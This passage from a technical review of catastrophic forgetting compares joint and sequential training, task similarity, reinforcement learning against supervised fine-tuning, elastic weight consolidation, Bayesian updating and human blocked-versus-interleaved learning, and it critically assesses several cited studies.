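| Joint training method, three tasks | Worst task | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Equal shares of useful questions | 54.6% | 68.9% |

Under plain GRPO, the model learned nothing from many questions, and ARC had far more of these than Zebra. The tasks therefore influenced the weights unequally, even though each supplied the same number of questions. Replacing the useless questions raised accuracy on the worst task by more than 20 points. Also drawing a third of the useful questions from each task added another two points. Because the model and its shared weights were the same in each case, a shortage of useful training explains most of the apparent interference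 between the tasks.

The tasks still competed to some extent in the nine-task experiment, where putting more emphasis on the worst task raised its accuracy but lowered the average. Because they had only 720 training steps to share, they were competing for training time as well as for weights. Much longer runs would be needed to separate the two effects.

### What makes the spatial gap large

The clearest measurements of a small spatial gap come from favorable conditions. In the robot study, joint training lowered performance by 4 to 5 points, and sequential training lowered it by a further 45 to 51. Both that study and Wang and colleagues' experiments started from large pretrained models, with a written instruction for each task and broadly similar amounts of data for most tasks. Changing any of these conditions can make the gap much larger.

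A model without enough capacity for all its tasks must do worse on some of them, regardless of the order of training. Marek and colleagues' small language model, for example, had no room left to learn Spanish without getting worse at English. Developers of multilingual models call the general problem the "curse of multilinguality". Adding related languages can improve performance at first, but if the model's size is fixed, its performance on each language eventually declines as developers add more. A larger model can offset this kind of spatial gap, but not one caused by contradictory targets.

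Tasks trained together can harm each other when nothing in the input indicates which task applies. Suppose a network sees a handwritten digit and must answer yes or no. One task is to say whether the digit is odd, and the other is to say whether it is greater than 4. Without a signal of which task applies, the network has to give the same answer for both. The correct answers agree for 0, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, but differ for 1, 3, 6 and 8, where any answer is wrong for one of the tasks. If all digits are equally common, average accuracy over the two tasks cannot exceed 80%, however large the network is. The same network could approach 100% if trained on either task alone. Adding an input that identifies the task removes this gap of 20 points.

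**Unbalanced data.** As with replay, the mix of data determines how conflicting tasks divide the loss. In the one-weight example, if a fraction f of the data comes from task A, joint training leaves A with a loss of

2(1 − f)²

If A supplies only a tenth of the data, its loss is 1.62, close to the loss of 2 after sequential training. Spatial and temporal interference are hard to separate here, because joint training approaches training on B alone as A's share of the data approaches zero. Even when one setting of the weights works for both tasks, a limited training run can end long before the network has learned the rarer task.

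## Does a larger shift cause more forgetting?

A larger shift in the data causes more forgetting when the inputs stay the same and only the desired outputs change. When the inputs change, forgetting often rises at first and then falls as the shift grows, so two completely different tasks can interfere less than two that are partly alike.

### The angle between two tasks

Take two linear tasks with one input each. Both inputs have length 1, the angle between them is θ, and some setting of the weights, w*, solves both tasks. The damage to task A depends on the overlap c and on the error e on task B when training on B begins. The overlap is cos θ, and the error depends on the angle too. Once the model has learned A, its weights differ from w* only in directions perpendicular to A's input. Let a be the length of this difference within the plane of the two inputs. Its component along B's input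 is a sin θ, which is the error on B. After training on B, A's squared error is therefore

a² cos² θ sin² θ

This is zero for identical inputs, because a model that solves A also solves B. It is also zero for perpendicular inputs, because updates for B don't change A's output. The error is greatest at 45 degrees, where it equals a²/4, and is only about 0.03a² at 10 or 80 degrees. The earlier two-weight example was close to the worst case, with inputs 53 degrees apart, a equal to 1, and a final squared error of 0.23 on A.

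Tasks with many inputs have several angles between them. Evron and colleagues prove that training on a second task is guaranteed not to cause forgetting of the first, whatever the targets, only if each of these angles is 0 or 90 degrees.

If the two tasks keep alternating, the most harmful angle gets smaller. In Evron and colleagues' formula, its squared sine is 1/k after k fits, which gives 45 degrees after two fits, about 18 degrees after ten and about 6 degrees after a hundred. At 5 degrees, the weights approach w* slowly, so the worst-case forgetting falls only from 0.004 after two fits to about 0.0035 after ten. At 45 degrees, it falls from 0.125 to 0.0005. An earlier paper by Doan and colleagues had suggested that similar tasks carry the greater risk, but Evron and colleagues use this result to show that, in the linear model, this is true only after several repetitions.

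All of this assumes that the tasks don't require different outputs for the same input. If the input stays the same and the target changes by an amount t, the overlap is 1 and the error on B is t, so A's squared error rises to t². A larger shift of this kind therefore always causes more forgetting. Consistent with this, Ibrahim's circuits, which were given new targets for the same inputs, forgot most when the targets were reversed.

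### Re-using units and activating new ones

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu also found the most forgetting at intermediate task similarity, in image networks that learn their own features. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) proposed an explanation. A small fixed network, the teacher, defined each task, and a second network, the student, was trained to match the teacher's outputs. In the simplest version, each teacher had one hidden unit. The student had two hidden units and separate output weights for each task, so it could match both teachers exactly. The similarity between the tasks was the overlap between the teachers' input weights, from 0 for perpendicular weights to 1 for identical ones.

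After the first task, one of the student's hidden units had specialized in it and the other was almost inactive. The safest way to learn the second task would be to activate the idle unit and leave the specialized one unchanged. Gradient descent does roughly this when the tasks are unrelated. When the tasks are identical, it mostly reuses the specialized unit, which does little harm because both tasks need the same feature. At intermediate similarity, the specialized unit already partly fits the second task, so training uses the idle unit to learn the rest but also adjusts the specialized unit, which worsens performance on the first task.

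Two opposite trends therefore produce the peak in forgetting. As similarity increased, the specialized unit changed faster after the switch and the idle unit grew more slowly. But fully re-using the specialized unit harmed the first task most when the tasks were unrelated, and less as similarity increased. In the linear formula, the factors cos² θ (overlap) and sin² θ (required change) play roles similar to these two trends. Sutton's 1986 argument that gradient descent changes the most useful units first thus applies best to tasks that resemble each other.

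Lee and colleagues found supporting evidence in networks trained first on one set of images and then on blends of that set with another. They also report that interleaving old and new data has large advantages when the tasks are very similar or unrelated, but can do worse than penalizing weight changes when the tasks are moderately similar.

Classifier drift cannot occur in the student because it has separate output weights. In networks where entirely new classes share an output layer with the old ones, this drift can still cause heavy forgetting.

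### The same questions with different answers

How much a language model forgets can depend as much on the fine-tuning method as on the task. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers from another source, often a stronger model. On-policy training uses answers the model has just produced itself, usually with a reward for correct ones.

*RL's Razor*, released in September 2025, compares reinforcement learning with supervised training on the same questions. The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning rewarded only success and included no penalty for moving away from the original model. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at equal performance on the new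 task. They measured forgetting on unrelated tests, such as general knowledge and programming for the language model and opening and closing drawers for the robot. As the new skill improved, scores on these tests barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised training, most sharply after training on mathematics.

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised training in two ways, because it uses the model's own answers and it also learns from wrong ones. To separate these, the researchers compared four training objectives on the chemistry questions:

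| Objective | Uses the model's current answers | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Yes | No | Low |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | No | High |
| SimPO | No | Yes | High |

1–0 Reinforce trains the model only on its own correct answers, while SimPO contrasts correct and wrong answers that all come from outside the model. The results suggest that the advantage comes from on-policy data.

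In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with models from two families, ranging from 1 to 8 billion weights. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, in percentage points. A negative loss means that performance on the other tasks improved slightly. The supervised answers came from a larger Llama model.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss on other tasks | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss on other tasks |
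|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method, learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little.

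*RL's Razor* offers a reason why the model's own answers are safer. Suppose a model gives a correct answer A 50% of the time, another correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Discarding the wrong answers leaves A with 83% and B with 17%. The paper proves that this is the closest distribution to the original that contains only correct answers. Reinforcement learning repeatedly moves the model towards such a distribution, whereas an outside source may always give a third correct answer that the model would almost never have produced.

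Chen and colleagues found that models forgot heavily when trained on the original model's own correct answers, even though that argument suggests this should also be safe. They used up to five answers per question, all generated before training began. A few fixed answers may represent a model's full range poorly, and repeated passes over them may push it towards those particular wordings. When they generated new answers before each pass through the data, the models forgot little or nothing and learned the new task about as well as with ordinary supervised training, or better.

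### Divergence from the original model

The central claim of *RL's Razor* is that one quantity predicts forgetting whatever the training method. For a question with possible answers y, the KL divergence of the trained model π from the original model π₀ is

Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y) / π(y)]

The researchers average this over questions from the new task, so they don't need any data from the old ones.

The most thorough test of the claim used a small network that had learned both to recognize clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. The network had ten outputs, one for each digit, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. Suppose the original network gives each of the five even answers a probability of 20% for such an image. It would still always be correct if fine-tuning left these probabilities unchanged, for a divergence of zero, or if fine-tuning raised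 the answer "0" to 96% and cut the other four to 1% each, for a divergence of about 2.1.

The researchers fine-tuned the networks on digits alone, then measured how much accuracy they lost on clothing. When this loss was plotted against the divergence, the results from all the training methods fell close to a single curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%, and changes in hidden activity for 52% to 55%. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

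The most persuasive test kept supervised training but changed the labels. When the labels came from the always-correct distribution closest to the original network's outputs, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. When the labels mapped every even digit to 0 and every odd digit to 1, it forgot much more. The images and the training method were the same, so the choice among equally correct labels must have made the difference.

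Chen and colleagues found a weaker relation. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit accounts for only 27% of the variation. Reinforcement learning always produced both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. But they also report figures for supervised training on the original model's answers and on a larger model's answers. In four of the six comparisons between these two methods, the model with the greater divergence forgot less.

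When tasks differ, a larger shift can even come with less forgetting. A Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning on Countdown had a divergence of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points on other tasks. The same model, trained on its own earlier answers to general knowledge questions, had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points. Each estimate used 100 examples, so measurement error may contribute, but it is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

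The two-task linear formula suggests why divergence might work well in one study and poorly in another. Treat the model's output as the center of a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Training on B changes the output for B by e, which gives a KL divergence of ½e². The damage to A is ½c²e², so

damage to A = c² × KL divergence on B

Divergence predicts forgetting perfectly for a single pair of tasks, because the overlap c is fixed, but c varies between pairs, so the same divergence can accompany very different amounts of forgetting. This fits the finding that divergence and forgetting were closely related in the digit-and-clothing network, where the tasks never changed, and more loosely related across Chen and colleagues' tasks. The formula is only an analogy for a large language model, and *RL's Razor* acknowledges that nobody yet knows the mechanism linking divergence to forgetting.

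*RL's Razor* calls this divergence a "distributional shift", but it measures how far the model has moved, which depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps as well as the data. The divergence alone therefore cannot show that a larger shift in the data causes more forgetting. The experiment with different labels is better evidence because it changed the data directly. It suggests that training towards outputs far from the model's existing ones causes more forgetting.

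Chen and colleagues also varied the distance to a new target in a simulation. They represented a model as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one that had to move to the new target. When the target was fairly close, reinforcement learning moved the second curve and left the first almost intact. As they moved the target farther away, it began to damage the first curve too. Reinforcement learning may therefore protect old knowledge less when a new task requires answers the model almost never gives.

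### Shifts between training stages

Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, tested two related tasks on a model with 7 billion weights that takes images and text. One task was to say how far to move a block sideways to center it on a tower, and the other was to judge whether a tower was stable. When the researchers used supervised training on one task and then the other, the model's performance on the earlier task quickly deteriorated. Supervised training on a mix of the two tasks gave reasonably good performance on both, so the order of the data caused much of the deterioration.

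Reinforcement learning on the same sequence largely preserved the first skill. The model began to give some answers in the wrong format, but all its correctly formatted answers were still right. The images and questions changed just as abruptly as in supervised training, so the size of that change cannot explain the difference in forgetting. The comparison involves one model and one order of tasks, and it is a side experiment in a study of whether such models generalize.

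*ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model with 8 billion weights in four stages. The model learned mathematics, then how to answer questions with a search engine, then how to serve customers of an online shop with up to fifteen software tools, and finally how to follow detailed instructions. The table gives its score on one test for each skill. The mathematics test is AIME, a competition for high school students.

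| After training on | Mathematics | Search | E-commerce | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 6.46 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.83 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.33 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| E-commerce | 6.04 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instructions | 10.21 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

The search stage lowered the model's mathematics score by only 2.5 points, but the e-commerce stage erased the rest of its gain in mathematics and nearly all of its gain in search. Search and e-commerce both involve calling tools, while mathematics does not, so surface similarity between tasks was a poor predictor of which skills the model would retain.

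The last stage contained no search training, yet it raised the search score by 18.9 points. Transfer may explain part of this gain, because instruction training alone raised the search score of a separate copy of the original model by 13.1 points. The recovery in mathematics is harder to explain by transfer, because the separate copy's mathematics score fell to zero. Some mathematical skill had probably survived the e-commerce stage in a form the model could not use, like the facts in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

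The search and e-commerce stages each began with supervised training and continued with reinforcement learning. To see which step changed the model more, Wang and colleagues took solutions written just after the mathematics stage and checked whether later versions of the model predicted the same next word or piece of a word. Later versions almost always agreed where the mathematics version had been confident. Where it had been uncertain, agreement on the AIME solutions was 73.8% after supervised search training and fell to 67.2% after supervised e-commerce training. Reinforcement learning hardly changed either figure. Wang and colleagues report no AIME scores between the two steps, so the results show where predictions changed, which may not be where the ability was lost. During the final stage, for example, agreement fell slightly while the AIME score rose.

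Wang and colleagues then tried to restore the lost skills by training further on a mixture of all four tasks. In one method, earlier versions of the model guided the current model's own answers word by word. This raised mathematics from 10.2 to 21.3 and search from 33.5 to 45.2, while the other two scores fell by less than two points. Supervised training on answers from specialist models restored slightly more of both skills, but it cut the score for following instructions from 84.8 to 53.6. The mixture included instruction data, so a supervised stage can damage a skill even when its task is present throughout.

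All these results come from one model and one fixed order of stages. That order confounds the size of each shift with the length of the sequence before it, so the experiment cannot show whether the e-commerce stage caused the most forgetting because it was the largest shift.

### Gradual shifts and intermediate stages

According to Lampinen, intermediate training stages that smooth the change in data help protect large language models against forgetting. In the linear model, the effect of such stages depends on what changes gradually.

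One kind of gradual shift replaces a single jump with a series of intermediate tasks. If the input turns through a total angle θ in n equal steps, with training run to the end at each step, the squared error on the first task becomes

a² cos²ⁿ(θ/n) sin² θ

For a 90-degree turn with a = 1, a direct switch causes no forgetting. Splitting the turn into two steps gives a squared error of 0.25, ten steps give 0.78 and ninety give 0.97, as in the earlier example of a rotating sequence. For a 45-degree turn, the error is 0.25 with a direct switch and 0.47 with ten steps. Gradual change causes more forgetting here because the small steps barely move the weights closer to w*.

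The other kind changes the mixture, gradually replacing old data with new. Suppose the two-weight model trains on A, then on A and B together, and finally on B alone. The middle stage takes the weights to (1, 1), which solves both tasks. B's gradient is zero there, so the last stage leaves the weights unchanged and the model forgets nothing, unless weight decay moves them. If A and B contradict each other, the middle stage doesn't prevent forgetting. In the one-weight example with targets of 1 and −1, it moves the weight to 0, and the last stage still takes it to −1.

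An intermediate stage of mixed data is thus a form of replay that can end before the final stage, provided that the tasks have a joint solution and the middle stage lasts long enough to find it. None of these language-model experiments compares such a stage with a direct switch, so they don't show how much it helps in practice. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues regenerated the answers with each pass. The answers changed a little each time, and the model forgot much less than with a fixed set. But the current model generated each new set, so the benefit may come from on-policy data rather than from gradual change.

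*ACLArena* shows that an intermediate stage can also have a drawback. The supervised steps taught the model to call the tools, and when Wang and colleagues skipped this step for search, reinforcement learning produced many badly formatted and unfinished answers. But the model's predictions on its earlier mathematical solutions changed most during these supervised steps, which included no mathematics.

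## Does ordered data harm every kind of learner?

Almost every experiment described so far used gradient descent, which computes each step from the current data and the current weights. The weights store what the network has learned, but not how strongly the old data support each value. A learner that also stored this might respond quite differently to the same sequence of data. If it did, the harm would come from how gradient descent handles ordered data.

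### Bayesian updating

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. Its starting probabilities are the prior. When data arrive, it multiplies the probability of each setting by the probability that this setting gives to the data, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The updated probabilities, the posterior, become the prior for the next data. Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, write the update for a second data set D₂ as

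p(w | D₁, D₂) = p(D₂ | w) p(w | D₁) / p(D₂ | D₁)

Applying the same rule to p(w | D₁) shows that the final posterior is proportional to

p(D₂ | w) p(D₁ | w) p(w)

The order of the factors doesn't change a product, so the learner ends with the same distribution over weights whether it receives D₁ first, D₂ first or both together, and its temporal gap is zero. The argument requires the data sets to be independent given the weights, meaning that someone who knew the correct weights could learn nothing more about D₂ from D₁. If a learner's model allows the correct weights to change over time, the learner will rightly rely more on recent data, and the order will matter.

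In the earlier two-weight example, training on A with gradient descent ends at (1, 0). A Bayesian learner with a prior centered on zero that treats the targets as exact has the same best estimate. But its posterior also includes information that gradient descent leaves out, namely that A's data determine w₁ but give no information about w₂. When the output for B turns out to be 0.8 too low, the Bayesian learner corrects it by changing only w₂, which rises from 0 to 1 and solves both tasks. Gradient descent splits the correction between the two weights, and the change in w₁ makes the output for A wrong.

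An even simpler case is estimating one number from noisy observations. With a very broad prior, the Bayesian rule moves the estimate 1/t of the way towards the t-th observation, so the estimate is the plain average of the observations. Gradient descent on the squared error moves the estimate in the same direction, but usually with a fixed learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, each later step removes a tenth of an observation's remaining influence, and less than 0.003% of the original influence is left after 100 steps.

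The full record takes a lot of memory, as it does in Bayesian linear regression. Even a Gaussian posterior over a million weights takes about 500 billion numbers to describe.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Practical methods keep a compressed version of the posterior, and *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) surveys many of them. One of the most influential is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived from the Bayesian rule. After training on task A, EWC trains on task B by minimizing

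L(w) = L_B(w) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − w*ᵢ)²

Here w* is the list of weights at the end of training on A, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information matrix. Near a minimum, it measures how sharply A's loss curves as weight i changes, and computing it requires only first derivatives. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back to its old value, and the springs are stiffer for the weights that matter most to A.

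EWC works perfectly in the two-weight example if A comes first. A's loss depends only on w₁, so F = (1, 0). The penalty holds w₁ at 1 and leaves w₂ free to change, so training on B ends at (1, 1).

EWC fails in the reverse order. Training on B first gives (0.84, 1.12), with F = (0.36, 0.64). Solving A then requires w₁ to rise by 0.16, and keeping B solved requires w₂ to fall by 0.12. EWC's separate penalties can't represent this link, because they only pull each weight towards its old value. With λ = 1, w₂ stays at 1.12 and w₁ stops at about 0.96, which leaves an error of 0.04 on A and 0.07 on B. The full posterior would reach (1, 1) in this order too, because it includes the pair terms in the curvature that EWC leaves out.

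Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on the scrambled digits of permuted MNIST. When trained with plain gradient descent, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all the weights equally protected the first task better but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned many tasks in sequence, and its error rate grew only modestly.

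They then trained networks on ten Atari games, one at a time but with returns to earlier games. Each game counted for at most 1 point, awarded for play at human level or better. The total for plain training stayed below 1. Networks with EWC learned several games, but scored lower than ten separate networks would have. The EWC networks also had other help, including a separate short-term store of experience and a few reserved weights for each game.

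Another experiment suggests a reason for the shortfall. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a single game, then added random noise to its weights. Noise that mostly avoided the weights with high Fisher values did less harm than uniform noise, so the values are informative. But noise confined to directions that should not have mattered at all, according to those values, did just as much harm as the noise that mostly avoided the important weights. EWC therefore underestimated the importance of some weights.

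Later results depend strongly on the benchmark. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original EWC study in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They confirmed that EWC significantly reduces forgetting on scrambled and rotated digits, though it slightly impairs new learning. But EWC barely helped when Cheng (2026), in *Context Channel Capacity*, trained a network on two digits at a time and required it to choose among all ten. Final accuracy was 18.9% with EWC and 18.7% with plain training.

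Cheng attributes the failure to treating each weight separately in a network with about 235,000 weights, but the network in Kirkpatrick's first digit experiment was larger, with about 478,000. A more likely reason is that two-digit tasks expose the network to classifier drift, whereas scrambled-digit tasks use all ten outputs throughout.

### Why careful Bayesian updating can still forget

Kessler and colleagues tested whether a more accurate posterior would solve the problem. They used a network with ten hidden units and five simple tasks, each of which involved separating two classes of points on a plane. They sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that converges on the true posterior if it runs long enough. The network reached 100% accuracy when trained on all five tasks together.

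For sequential training, Kessler and colleagues fitted a mixture of bell curves to the samples from each task and used it as the prior for the next. The network still forgot earlier tasks and did worse than a cruder approximation that had separate outputs for each task. They attribute the failure to the mixture, which gave too little probability to weights that later tasks needed. Exact updating is therefore still order-invariant, but approximating the posterior closely enough is very hard even for a tiny network.

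In a second experiment, the updates were exact but the model was too simple to fit both tasks. It estimated a single number from 110 observations centered on −1 and then from 110 centered on 1. The estimate ended near 0, which fits neither task. With 20 observations from the first task and 200 from the second, it would end near 0.82. Joint training would produce the same estimates, so the loss is entirely a spatial gap, as in the earlier one-weight example with targets of 1 and −1. Kessler and colleagues instead describe it as forgetting despite exact inference.

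A model can avoid much of the difficulty by restricting Bayesian updating to a small part of itself. In *Learning to Continually Learn with the Bayesian Principle* (2024), a neural network converts each example into a simple probability term, and the learner multiplies these terms together. The learner does no gradient descent while the tasks arrive, so later tasks can't overwrite the network's weights.

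Kessler and colleagues built a related system that represents each class by a bell curve around a typical example. On the two-digit tasks it reached 93.7%, compared with 33.0% for an earlier Bayesian method that tracks uncertainty about every weight. Gradient descent still trained the part of the system that processes the images, and the system kept 200 old examples per task. With stored examples, the earlier method reached only 53.0%, so they probably don't explain the whole difference.

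### Blocked and interleaved practice in people

Giving people and networks the same sequence is another way to test whether order itself does the harm. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) reviews an experiment in which volunteers learned which trees to plant in two gardens. The trees varied in their number of leaves and branches, with five levels of each. In one garden only the leaves determined whether a tree would grow, and in the other only the branches. A picture of the garden appeared before each tree, and the volunteers learned the rules from the rewards and penalties that followed their choices.

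One group practiced one garden at a time in long blocks, while another practiced with the gardens randomly interleaved. Both groups then took a test that mixed the gardens and gave no feedback. The blocked group did better, even though this format should have favored the interleaved group, which had practiced switching.

*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the data, which covered 200 practice trials per garden. The blocked group's advantage was statistically significant but moderate (t(93) = 2.32, p = 0.022), roughly half a standard deviation if the groups were about equal in size. Both groups made careless errors about equally often, but people in the interleaved group tended to blend the two rules, so that branches influenced their choices where only leaves counted.

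A standard network showed the opposite pattern on a simplified version of the experiment, which used blurred spots that varied in horizontal and vertical position. An extra input indicated which task applied. The network learned both tasks perfectly with interleaved training, but with blocked training it applied the second rule to both tasks regardless of this input.

Whether blocking helps people depends on the task. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, cite a study of how people learn to sort items into two categories. When one feature determined the category, people learned 0.47 standard deviations better if they saw all the examples of one category before the other. When they had to combine two features, they learned 0.33 standard deviations better from mixed examples.

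Russin and colleagues reproduced both effects in a single network that could learn in two ways. It could change its weights by gradient descent, or it could infer a rule from examples in its input while its weights stayed fixed (in-context learning). Learning through the weights worked better with mixed examples because, when examples were blocked, training on the second category erased what the network had learned about the first. In-context learning worked better with blocked examples. This advantage came from the network's earlier training on blocked practice problems, but two older language models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, also showed it without that training.

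### A network that benefits from blocking

To explain the result with trees, Flesch and colleagues added two mechanisms to a standard network. The first, context gating, protects old learning. Each hidden unit receives a positive signal from one task input and a negative signal from the other. A unit outputs zero when its total input is negative, so it can be active in one task and silent in the other. Backpropagation doesn't change the weights leading into a silent unit, so training on the second task leaves the first task's units largely unchanged.

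When the researchers set the gating weights by hand, forgetting disappeared. They then had the network learn these weights. After each step of gradient descent, a Hebbian rule strengthened the connections between task inputs and hidden units that were active together, and a decay term kept the weights from growing without limit. Over time, the two task inputs came to have opposite effects on many hidden units.

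The second mechanism makes mixed practice harder. The task signal fades slowly, so part of the previous signal carries over to each new trial:

sₜ = (1 − α) xₜ + α sₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is the true task signal on trial t, sₜ is the signal the network receives, and α sets how much of the previous signal carries over. Suppose α is 0.5 and the network has just finished a long run of task 1, so its signal is (1, 0). On the first trial of task 2 it receives (0.5, 0.5), which doesn't distinguish the tasks, and on the next it receives (0.25, 0.75). This ambiguity lasts only a few trials in blocked practice but keeps returning in mixed practice, where the network learns a compromise between the two rules.

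With both mechanisms, the network did better after blocked practice than after mixed practice, and its main type of error was the same as people's. In a version with a very slow signal, 41.3% of the hidden units specialized in a single task after blocked practice, while 99.4% were not specialized for any particular task after mixed practice.

The protection required a careful balance between the two learning rules and, in the basic version, a task signal that was the largest source of variation in the input. The network forgot more as the blocks got longer, though it still forgot less than a standard network when they were twice as long. Flesch and colleagues tested only two tasks, and they cite work in which gating alone was not enough for longer sequences of tasks.

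### Similar patterns of interference

People can also show the same pattern of interference as a network. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) taught about 300 people where six plants grew on a circular map in summer and in winter. A fixed angle separated each plant's two positions, for example 120 degrees clockwise. After 120 trials, participants learned six new plants for another 120 trials. The angle stayed the same for one group, changed by 30 degrees for the second and by 180 degrees for the third. The researchers then retested everyone on the first six plants.

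Holton and colleagues trained a simple linear network on the same sequence each person saw. After the 30-degree change, the networks learned the new plants quickly but applied the new angle to the old ones. After the 180-degree change, they learned more slowly, stored the second task in perpendicular directions and kept the first angle. Interference was greater between similar tasks, as in the earlier student-and-teacher networks. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also reports interference between similar but not identical tasks in both brains and networks.

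People showed the same trend, but to a lesser extent. Of those in the 30-degree group who had learned the second task, 47.5% mainly used its angle when they returned to the first task, and the rest kept the original angle. Those who switched had adapted better to the new plants. Their accuracy fell by 6 points when the plants first appeared, compared with 21 points for the others. They were also better at applying the rule to a plant whose winter position they had never been told, but worse at remembering the individual summer positions.

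Changing the size of a network's starting weights reproduced this difference. With small starting weights, training reshapes the hidden units around the structure of the task. With large ones, the hidden units stay close to their random starting state, and most of the learning happens in the output weights. After the 30-degree change, networks with small starting weights used the wrong angle essentially every time, while the others did so with a probability of 0.20. Both kinds learned by gradient descent from the same data in the same order. However, networks with large starting weights did worse on the plant with the missing winter position, averaging 0.59 compared with 0.94 for the others.

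A network's earlier training also affects how quickly it forgets. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, taught a standard network to answer ten yes-or-no questions about pictures, such as whether a picture contained a red object. They added one question at a time while the network kept practicing the old ones. At each stage, they also trained a copy of the network on the new question alone. Every copy forgot the first question, but the more often the network had practiced that question, the more slowly the copy forgot it.

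### Context channel capacity

Cheng argues that forgetting depends on how much information about the current task reaches the weights used for prediction. The context is any signal that helps to identify the task, such as a task number. The context channel capacity, C, is the most information, measured in bits, that this signal can carry into those weights. Identifying one of K equally likely tasks takes log₂ K bits, or about 2.3 bits for five tasks. Cheng's central claim is that, unless C is at least log₂ K,

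average forgetting ≥ (1 − C / log₂ K) × maximum forgetting

A network that uses the same weights for every task has C = 0. According to the formula, it must forget as much as possible, however it trains. Cheng compared several methods on the two-digit tasks, measuring forgetting as the average drop from the best accuracy on each earlier task:

| Method | Training data | C | Accuracy | Forgetting |
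|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | One task after another | 0 | 18.7% | 97.1 points |
| EWC | One task after another | 0 | 18.9% | 97.6 points |
| Penalty on changed outputs | One task after another | 0 | 24.2% | 54.8 points |
| Replay | One task after another, plus 200 old examples per task | 0 | 85.9% | 12.5 points |
| CFlow | Tasks in varying random orders, with replay | 0 | 92.4% | 6.1 points |
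| Hypernetwork given the task number | All tasks in random order | High | 98.8% | 0 points |

These results contradict the formula. The first five methods all have a capacity of zero, yet their forgetting ranges from 6 to 98 points. The proof assumes that weights not generated for a given task perform at about chance level on it. This assumption fails for weights that suit every task, such as (1, 1) in the two-weight example, which need no context. The last step of the proof also drops a subtracted term, which makes the bound stronger than the argument supports. Keeping that term would lower the predicted minimum for five tasks to about two thirds of the maximum, but three of the five methods would still fall below it.

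The claim of zero forgetting depends on the hypernetwork, a network that generates another network's weights from the context. Cheng trained it on all five tasks in random order, not in the sequence that makes other networks forget, so its result is better interpreted as a success of joint training.

It also needs the task number at test time. Its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 1.2% when it was given the wrong one. The correct task number narrowed its choice to two digits, while the other methods had to choose among ten.

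A second version replaced the task number with the average and spread of the pixel values in the current batch. It reached 98.9% accuracy on digits, as long as every image in the batch came from the same task. On color photographs, where these values hardly differ between tasks, accuracy was only 54.4%, compared with 77.7% with the task number. A third version inferred the task from the slopes of the loss and reached 77.0%, but it needed correctly labeled examples of the task at test time.

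A network needs some task information when the same input requires different answers, as with the trees. But a task signal doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. Flesch's standard network received the correct signal throughout blocked training and learned to ignore it, and CFlow also ignored its context. Gating is better evidence that context helps, because the network learned its tasks in sequence and the signal determined which weights changed.

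How much harm a shift in the data does therefore depends on the learner. A sequence that would leave an exact Bayesian learner no worse off can make a network forget its first task almost entirely, and in the tree experiment people learned better from blocks than from mixed practice. The claim that shifting data are the main cause of forgetting should be read as applying to ordinary gradient descent, where a long shift away from old data is very harmful.
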